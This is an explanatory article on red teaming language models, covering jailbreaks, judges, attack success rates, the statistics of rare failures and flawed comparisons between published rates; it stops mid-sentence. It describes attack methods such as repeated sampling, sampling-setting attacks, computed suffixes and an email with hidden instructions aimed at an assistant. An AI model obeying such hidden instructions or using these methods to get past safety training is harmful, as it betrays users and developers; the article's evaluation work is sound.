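# Red teaming language models: how testers search for failures, and how the findings differ from benchmark averages

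## What red teaming is and what a benchmark average leaves out

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it fail. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as proactively attacking a model to identify its vulnerabilities. The usual alternative is a static benchmark, a fixed set of prompts on which researchers score every model the same way and report an average. Developers rely on both, and the two can give very different impressions of the same system. A chatbot may handle nearly every benchmark question well, yet a determined tester may need only ten minutes to make it do something its developer promised it would never do.

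A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), treats a chatbot's other abilities, such as following instructions, as something training builds on top of next-token prediction.

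A model trained only on web text will continue an abusive passage about as readily as any other. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they train the model further on examples of good replies, or on people's ratings of its replies, until it mostly behaves as they want. As a result, the model learns to refuse some requests, but it also refuses harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Lin and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A chatbot that refused every request would pass any test for harmful output, but it would be useless.

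### The terms, with a library chatbot

Suppose a town library plans to put a chatbot on its website to recommend books. The chatbot's one rule is that it must never invent a book. Before the launch, the library asks a few people to try to make it break that rule.

The *target model* is whatever the testers are testing, which here is the whole product, including the language model, the library's instructions to it and the catalogue search it uses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's red team warn that attacks on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model miss faults in the parts around it.

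A *base request* is a plain statement of what the tester wants the target to do wrong, such as "recommend a novel that nobody wrote". An *attack* is a specific input, or a whole conversation, that the tester makes from the base request. For example, she might ask for the sequel to a novel that has none and see whether the chatbot supplies a title. A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. If the library had trained its chatbot to decline requests for reviews of imaginary books, and a tester got such a review by asking differently, that would be a jailbreak. A chatbot that makes up a sequel for a trusting patron has also failed, but no jailbreak was involved.

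The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The library could use a librarian, a script that looks up each title in the catalogue, or a second language model, and their verdicts would sometimes differ. The script would count a real book as invented if the library didn't own it. The librarian might accept a made-up title if the chatbot made clear it was a joke.

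Automatic judges can disagree widely about the same replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight of them over identical replies to harmful requests. On 520 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one judge recorded failures in 1.9% of cases and another in 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The judge with the highest count flagged about 40 replies, and 32 of those looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It scored each reply without looking at the request, so it could flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb.

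The *attack success rate* is the share of base requests for which the judge records a failure, under a stated number of tries. Write D for the set of base requests, and let I(q) equal 1 if the judge records a failure on request q and 0 if not. Then

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(q), summed over every q in D.

If the testers try 40 base requests and the librarian records an invented book on 6 of them, the attack success rate is 15%. Suppose the testers then get ten replies to each request and count an attack as successful if any of the ten contains an invented book. The rate will probably go up even though the chatbot hasn't changed. This is one reason researchers dispute comparisons between published rates.

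A *threat model* is a description of who might cause the failure, and with what access, effort and aim. For the library, this might be a patron who asks in good faith and never checks the answer, a teenager with a free evening who wants a funny screenshot, or someone who can add a false title to the catalogue for the chatbot to read. Bullwinkel and colleagues include well-meaning users among the people a red team should imitate. They also describe a scammer who attacks an assistant without ever talking to it, by sending the victim an email with hidden instructions that the assistant reads when it summarises the victim's mail.

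In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the threat model as part of what a success rate means. In their account, the threat model has to specify what counts as failure, which distribution the base requests come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without these details, it is hard to know what a 15% success rate measures.

### From war games to hand-written attacks

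The term "red teaming" comes from the United States military. In the early 1960s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the name for people an organisation pays to break into its networks or buildings under agreed rules and report how they did it. AI developers have used the term more loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that serious questions remain about what AI red teaming means and how it relates to the security practice. They think red teaming is useful as a broad label, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater".

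In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Some of those users set out to corrupt it, and it was soon posting racist and sexist tweets. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) conclude from this that any model facing the public has to withstand deliberate attack. They also cite evidence that people behave worse towards machines even when they aren't planning an attack. In one experiment, profanity rose almost thirtyfold when people talked to a chatbot called Cleverbot instead of to another person. A test set of polite conversation between humans would contain very little of this behaviour.

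Dialogue researchers then began to collect attacks systematically. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) adapted its procedure from a secure programming contest in which some teams write software and others look for security flaws in it. The paper tested a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe. The classifier scored 83.4 out of 100 on its benchmark, a collection of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The score is an F1, which combines the share of offensive messages the classifier identified with the share of messages it flagged that were in fact offensive.

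Paid crowdworkers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points in a round, with two tries per point, so they could learn from a message that got caught. In the first round they averaged 4.56 points. They mostly avoided swearing and used negation and figures of speech instead. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had got through and had the workers try again, and by the third round the average had fallen to 1.6. It rose to 2.89 when workers could place their message inside a conversation, where the question before it can make a harmless sentence cruel.

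Two years later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to the chatbots themselves in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. Crowdworkers held natural 14-turn conversations while trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply, then marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. They produced 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. Workers had more success when their instructions told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics and avoid obvious profanity. People had to invent all these attacks by hand until Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had another language model write the test cases.

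### One failure, no failures, and an average

Suppose someone at the library claims that the chatbot never invents a book. One confirmed invention refutes the claim. The testers don't need a sample of conversations, only a record of that one and a judge whom people trust. If they find nothing, they have shown only that these people, with these ideas and this many hours, didn't find an invented book, and someone with a better idea may still find one.

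A benchmark average is a different kind of statement. Say the chatbot answers 998 of 1,000 benchmark questions without inventing anything. Its score of 99.8% describes those thousand questions. It extends to the library's patrons only so far as patrons ask questions of the same kind, and it hardly extends at all to a person who has spent an evening learning where the chatbot is weak. *Reality Check* (2025) makes a related contrast: red teaming can simulate real-world usage in a way that static benchmarks cannot. The average also hides which two questions went wrong. Perhaps both were about sequels, and the chatbot fails on most questions about sequels, of which the benchmark had three. (How rare failures hide behind a good average is a statistical problem in its own right.)

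Xu and colleagues measured the size of such a gap. They had people judge whether chatbots' replies to two sets of 180 inputs were acceptable. One set came from the Wikipedia comments, which contain plenty of abuse but were not written to provoke a chatbot. The other came from the adversarial conversations. A chatbot trained to change the subject when talk turned offensive gave acceptable replies to 100% of the Wikipedia inputs and 78.3% of the adversarial ones. Another version, which used a separate classifier to screen messages, scored 97.8% and 94.4%. The first chatbot would look slightly better if judged only on the Wikipedia inputs, but it gave unacceptable replies to the adversarial inputs about four times as often as the second.

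The judges behind these figures applied a strict standard, and thought that most people would find the reply unsafe in only 9.4% of the adversarial cases for the subject-changing chatbot. The 180 adversarial inputs were also fixed before the test. The researchers sampled them from conversations with several chatbots so that the set would not favour attacks on any one of them. They then gave every chatbot the same inputs, so that differences in the workers' skill would not distort the comparison. This was reasonable, but it made the inputs another static benchmark, though a harder one. During collection, the workers had adjusted their attacks to the chatbot they were talking to, and nobody did this during the test.

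People can also make the opposite mistake and treat the results of a search as a failure rate. On the adversarial messages that Dinan and colleagues collected, their original classifier had an F1 score of zero because they kept only messages it had missed. That score doesn't measure how often the classifier would miss offensive messages on an ordinary forum. Similarly, testers who find three invented books in an afternoon have shown that the library's chatbot invents books, but not whether this happens to one patron in fifty or one in fifty thousand. A library that could tolerate occasional inventions would need to estimate the rate using questions like those its patrons actually ask.

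### Three uses of red teaming

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes work meant to discover, measure and try to reduce harmful outputs at the same time. These aims conflict somewhat.

A tester who wants to find unknown failures should keep changing her approach, and can stop and report as soon as she confirms one. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks are little help here because each dataset measures harms that somebody had already thought of. To find out whether a new model could run voice scams, Microsoft's red team connected it to speech software and built a working demonstration.

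Using red teaming for measurement requires a known failure, a fixed set of base requests, a stated judge and a stated amount of effort. This use has become very common. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming as traditionally a source of qualitative information that researchers increasingly turn into numbers, and Wan and colleagues found attack success rates in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. These numbers can easily reflect the testers' skill as well as the target's weakness. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project, workers got better with practice, and those who stayed on had been more successful from the start. Xu and colleagues therefore cautioned against ranking chatbots by how often workers had provoked them during data collection.

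To fix a failure, developers want many labelled examples of it, so that they can retrain the model or build a filter. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data served this purpose too, with 5,080 dialogues for training and 191 held back for testing. A classifier trained on the new dialogues reached an F1 score of 80.8 on the held-back ones, while the best classifier trained without them reached 61.5. Xu and colleagues attributed the gain to training data that closely resembled the test data, so the higher score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle new kinds of attack.

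Researchers now gather evidence about failures in several ways. Statistical theory gives the odds that a test of a given size will catch a failure of a given rarity. Specialists probe models in their own fields, and crowds probe them for pay or prizes. Language models write test prompts, and automated searches alter prompts and keep the variants that work best. Other researchers run controlled comparisons, keeping the request the same and changing only the language, the role they give the model, or the medium, such as a picture or a voice. Once a product is public, its users run into failures that no tester looked for, but there is usually no count of the conversations that went well.

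## Statistical theory: how rare failures hide behind a low average

A chatbot's replies to the same question vary by chance, so a single reply is weak evidence of how it usually handles that question. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that one sampled reply to it shows a given failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many prompts, including jailbreaks that seem not to work, have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. If a prompt makes the chatbot invent a book one time in a hundred, about 99 of every 100 testers who try it once won't see the failure and may conclude that the prompt is harmless.

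### Many tries at one prompt

Call the elicitation probability p. One reply avoids the failure with probability 1 − p. If the replies are independent, k of them all avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, which leaves

P(at least one failure in k replies) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.01, the formula gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten replies, 63% in a hundred and 99% in five hundred. The chance reaches one half when k is roughly 0.693/p, if p is small. A prompt that fails one time in a thousand therefore needs about 693 tries for an even chance of failure. Few people would type the same question that often, but a short script could send it that many times in about an hour.

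The formula assumes that every reply starts from a fresh conversation and that nothing changes between tries. It would overstate the danger if the library blocked anyone who asked the same odd question ten times. It is also of little use with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The model then gives the same reply every time, at least in principle, so p is either 0 or 1.

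### Two models with the same average

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, take a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A has a 0.001 chance of inventing a book on each question. B always invents a book on one particular question, perhaps about the sequel to a certain novel, and never on the other 999. Both have an average failure rate of 0.001, and both would typically score about 99.9% on the benchmark.

An attacker would find A and B very different. He can use any question against A, but he needs about 693 tries for an even chance of getting an invented book. With B, one try is enough if he picks the right question, and no other question will ever work. B's failure is also easy to miss in testing. A tester who draws 100 of the 1,000 questions at random will leave out the bad one 90% of the time, and asking each of her 100 questions ten times doesn't improve her chances.

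Both models have the same average, but the highest elicitation probability is 0.001 for A and 1 for B. Which number matters depends on the threat model. If trusting patrons ask all the questions equally often, the two chatbots will invent about the same number of books in a year. If somebody posts B's bad question online for others to try, B becomes much worse than A.

Real models fall between A and B, with some requests that fail often and many that fail rarely. The success rate after N tries per request is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests, each with its own p. Putting the average p into the formula instead overstates the result. For model B with 693 tries per question, it would give failures on half the questions, when the true figure is still one in a thousand.

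Estimating each request's p from a small test and putting those estimates into the formula causes the opposite error. A request with a true p of 0.001 will usually produce no failures in 100 tries. The tester then records its p as zero, and the formula predicts no failures however large N gets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Each try repeated the whole process, including writing the attack, so their p applies to a base request rather than to one fixed prompt. When they used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000, this plug-in method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average.

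Their own method was off by 1.66 points. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the spread of p across all the requests. It therefore treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as having a p that is probably small, rather than zero. Under this curve, the share of requests that have not failed after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a smaller α means more requests with a p very close to zero. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters did worse than a trained attack generator on the first try, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. However, the curve predicts that every request will fail given enough tries, which would be badly wrong for model B.

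### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the library draws 1,000 questions at random from those its patrons ask, and the chatbot answers all of them without inventing a book. How high could its failure rate still be? If the true rate is p, a clean run of n answers has probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

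When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the library, it gives a limit of 0.3%, so a chatbot that invented no books in 1,000 answers could still invent up to 300 in every 100,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, the library would need three million answers with no invented books.

The rule is familiar from drug trials, where researchers often have to interpret the absence of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero recorded events don't show a treatment to be harmless. It also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. A red team has to check its judge in the same way, because if the judge catches only half of the invented books, the limit doubles to 6/n.

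The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which may be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect nobody saw in trials seem more common than it is. Even for a chatbot that never invents anything, a test of 30 questions gives an upper limit of 10%.

The ceiling also applies only to the average over whatever the testers sampled from, and only if the draws were independent. Ten replies to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent draws, as model B shows. If the testers draw 100 of B's questions and find no failures, their ceiling of 3% is correct, since B's average is 0.1%. But an attacker who knows the bad question will still succeed every time, because he doesn't draw questions at random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language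 Models*, give this as a reason to study rare failures, since inputs that are very rare in training can become common when someone searches for them.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may test a few hundred prompts before releasing a model that then receives millions. Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures after release from the probability that each test prompt would produce a failure (its elicitation probability).

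*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 0.5. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one reply to each of the n prompts, or

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Models A and B show how far these can differ when the average is the same.

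| Over the 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.1% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 0.5) | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues saw something like model A's pattern, with a high aggregate risk even though no single prompt failed often.

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include the worst prompt in 100,000. The researchers therefore measured how quickly the elicitation probability rises among the worst prompts in their test, and assumed that it keeps rising in the same way. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

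1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score goes up with p. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 become about −1.53, −0.83 and 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the share of prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, the top score goes with 1/1,000 and the tenth with 10/1,000.
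4. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then turn the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the library tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line runs from p = 0.01 for the tenth-worst prompt to p = 0.1 for the worst. Extending the line gives p = 0.32 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and p = 0.56 for the worst of 100,000. By this forecast, patrons will eventually send a prompt that produces an invented book more than half the time, even though no prompt in the test did so more than one time in ten.

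The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three distributions, and the tail of one, the Gumbel, is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink with longer training. They suggest that later work check which of the three distributions fits each case.

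To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most of the experiments, the failure was one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate its probability from the target model's token probabilities without sampling replies, but this calculation left out replies that gave the same information in other words. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

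The Gumbel-tail method's average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, had an error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The baseline also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release a model too early.

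Across all these settings, the Gumbel-tail forecast came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when counting only forecasts for 90,000 prompts made from 900. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. One likely reason for these large misses is that the method relies on only ten prompts, so a single unusual one can tilt the line.

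In a smaller experiment more relevant to red teaming, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. They counted a reply as a failure if it contained a telltale word. The forecast gave the right warning in 75% of the cases where no test prompt failed more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did.

Red teams might also use such forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

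All of this assumes that the prompts a model receives after release come from the same source as those in the test. The simulated attackers wrote their prompts without seeing the target's replies and never changed their approach. Real attackers adapt, as the crowdworkers attacking Dinan and colleagues' classifier did when they switched from swearing to figures of speech. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that developers update their forecasts from live traffic, which would help with gradual changes but less with a new trick in the hours after somebody invents it.

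### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling because it takes so much computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues did sample, using five small models whose weights anyone can download. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, worded plainly and without jailbreaks. For each request they collected one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled ones, and a judge model scored them all.

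| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only about five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 232. A request can count among the 232 even if the model rarely complies with it. By the repeated-sampling formula, a request with an elicitation probability of only 0.00007 has an even chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000.

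Which model looked safer also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that. A comparison based on a handful of replies would have favored Llama-3.1-8B, the wrong choice for a setting where users can keep trying.

With so many replies, the judge also has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful reply even from a model that never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests false alarms are rarer than that, at least for refusals worded like that model's. Still, Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error, and the last column probably includes some of its mistakes.

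Few testers can afford 10,000 replies to every request, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to get the same estimates. They used *importance sampling*, in which one samples from a different distribution that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the difference. In their case, the different distribution was an altered copy of the target model. They shifted the copy's internal activations so that it refused less, and sampled replies from the copy. Each harmful reply then counted according to how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy:

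estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_target(x) / P_copy(x), summed over the k sampled replies x.

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels reply x harmful and 0 if not, and each P term is one model's probability of producing that exact reply.

Suppose the library's chatbot responds to some prompt with a certain invented title once in 10,000 replies, and an altered copy does so half the time. Each reply from the copy that contains the title then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 replies from the copy will contain it, so the estimated rate for the original chatbot is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001, which is correct. If the library had sampled 500 replies from the original chatbot instead, it would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the title.

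The copy must stay fairly close to the original. If it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never produce, most of the weights are tiny, and a few large ones dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues blended the copy with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. With these changes, importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

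The method also worked on more ordinary failures, such as flattery and made-up facts, and saved the most where failures were rarest. One test question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. In one reply Llama-3.1-8B reported finding no reliable information, and in another it supplied a Latin name and a habitat.

The smallest probability estimates are hard to check. One estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion. Comparing it with 10,000 ordinary replies cannot confirm it, because the sample would almost certainly contain no failures whether the true probability was one in a trillion or one in a million.

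A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to another wording of the same request. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the researchers used the wording with the highest estimated risk for each request. A tester who can sample only a fixed number of replies may therefore do better to divide them among several wordings than to use only one.

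Using estimates from 30% of the reworded requests, Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the worst elicitation probability among the rest. This was a fairly easy test. The rewordings were split at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups, and the researchers were mostly predicting results for new wordings of requests they had already measured.

The method requires the model's weights, so a commercial chatbot's developer could use it, but outsiders with only website access can't. The five models were also small, answered without reasoning at length first, and had no separate filters, so the percentages may be very different for a large commercial product.

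### Rare inputs, and which way to be wrong

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and let the reply vary. Wu and Hilton studied the opposite case, in which the input is random and the model always gives the same reply to the same input. They worked with tiny language models of one, two and four layers, and asked how often a random string of tokens would make the model predict one particular token next. They ran each model on about four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

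Wu and Hilton then gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with so few runs almost always returns an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). Importance sampling, this time over inputs, gave the best results overall, but it has to find at least one input that causes the failure, and red teams face the same problem. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extending it into the range where the failure would occur. This was less accurate but doesn't depend on finding an example. A developer could in principle use a method of this kind to learn of a failure that every tester had missed, though so far it has only been tried on single tokens in very small models.

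In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up on models of the same size, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searching over inputs still often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their alternative splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event could be six one-in-ten steps in a row. They apply this to the model's internal activations, moving closer to the failure at each step.

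How well the new method compared with earlier ones depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored mistakes. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the best earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about weapons instructions might reasonably prefer the higher estimate, but the library might not, because it would have to pay someone to look into every false alarm about an invented novel.

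## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose the library is choosing between two chatbots. One vendor reports an attack success rate of 5% and the other reports 15%. The first chatbot could have the lower rate without being safer if its testers asked each question once while the other vendor's testers asked fifty times, or if the first vendor's judge overlooks most invented books.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports the conclusion that one system is safer than another, or that one attack works better. They use the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe only the patients in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is also predicting how other patients will do, and assuming that three-year survival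 matters more than other outcomes, such as side effects. She would reject a trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red teamers often publish similarly mismatched comparisons.

### What a success rate estimates

On this view, an attack success rate estimates an unknown quantity, the *attack success probability*, written α. The threat model defines most of α by specifying the success criterion, the distribution of base requests and the attacker's conditions. Researchers also have to state how they combine several tries at one request into a single result. The success criterion here is the correct verdict on any possible reply, which a judge can only approximate.

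For the library, α could be the chance that the chatbot names at least one book that was never published in ten replies to a question drawn at random from those patrons ask. If another library defines α for one reply instead of ten, the two rates estimate different things.

A comparison then has to meet two requirements. The two values of α must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must be a good estimate of its own α (*measurement validity*). A bigger test reduces random error but doesn't help with either requirement. A precise definition of failure isn't enough either, because testers could define failure as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

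### One reply against the best of 392

Their first case is a study of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack. That attack changes only the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens. GCG, a rival attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request, scored 0.31.

For GCG, the researchers searched for a string for 500 steps and took one reply to the final version. For their own attack, they collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one. Their attack's 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. By the repeated-sampling formula, a request with an elicitation probability of only 0.01 will produce at least one success in 392 replies 98% of the time.

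GCG might still have the lower success rate if both methods had the same number of tries. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using 392 of the strings produced during its search.

They also reran the experiment on Huang and colleagues' 100 base requests, with 49 replies under every setting. For the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely). The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but a larger number went from almost no chance to a small one.

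As with models A and B, the same average success rate can come from very different spreads across requests, and repeated tries raise the success rate more when the chance of success is spread over more requests. Huang and colleagues concluded that certain settings made the model more vulnerable. But for the 13B model, most of the effect came from combining random settings with many tries, though for the 7B model the success rate on a single try did rise with temperature.

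The same problem affects claims that jailbreaks work better than plain requests. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, but gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request and each plain request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of the same 160 plain requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

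The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies, which is a rather generous assumption because their paper is about how much judges can distort a rate. Still, only a very large disagreement would restore the lead of most of the 17 jailbreaks over plain requests. The researchers recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-k rate for a new jailbreak first show that it beats k tries at the plain request.

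Two attack success rates with the same label can measure different things. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%. Rates also differ in whether the attacker tuned the attack on the test requests.

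### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first try, and with more than 80% in some categories. Either these models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Several of the ten ask whether the chatbot *can* do something, such as write campaign material for different groups of voters. Llama 3 answered that request by saying it could and asking for more details. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above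 80% in this category on two OpenAI models, as evidence that the models ignored an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues' reading suggests that the models were mostly answering permitted questions.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because the requests in one category may be easier to get past the model than those in another. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the questions about adult content were milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real conversations with a deployed chatbot, because it would then show which failure is more common per request in actual use.

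### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly records as failures. In a one-shot test, a fraction α of the replies are real failures, and the judge records TPR × α of them. The remaining 1 − α are acceptable, and the judge wrongly records FPR × (1 − α). On average, then,

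ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates can still differ by 14 points. Their figures imply these error rates:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
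| Second system | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge is stricter with the second system, so that system looks worse. Testing more requests would only make the false difference more precise.

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, the measured failure rate is 5.85%. About 85% of the recorded failures are false alarms.

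Judges treat models differently. In tests of one attack, Claude 2.1 had its own way of replying safely, which both judges often misclassified as harmful. For two later models, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. The type of attack can also affect the judge. Strings of nonsense characters may lead a model to write confused replies, which some common judges count as successes.

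If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

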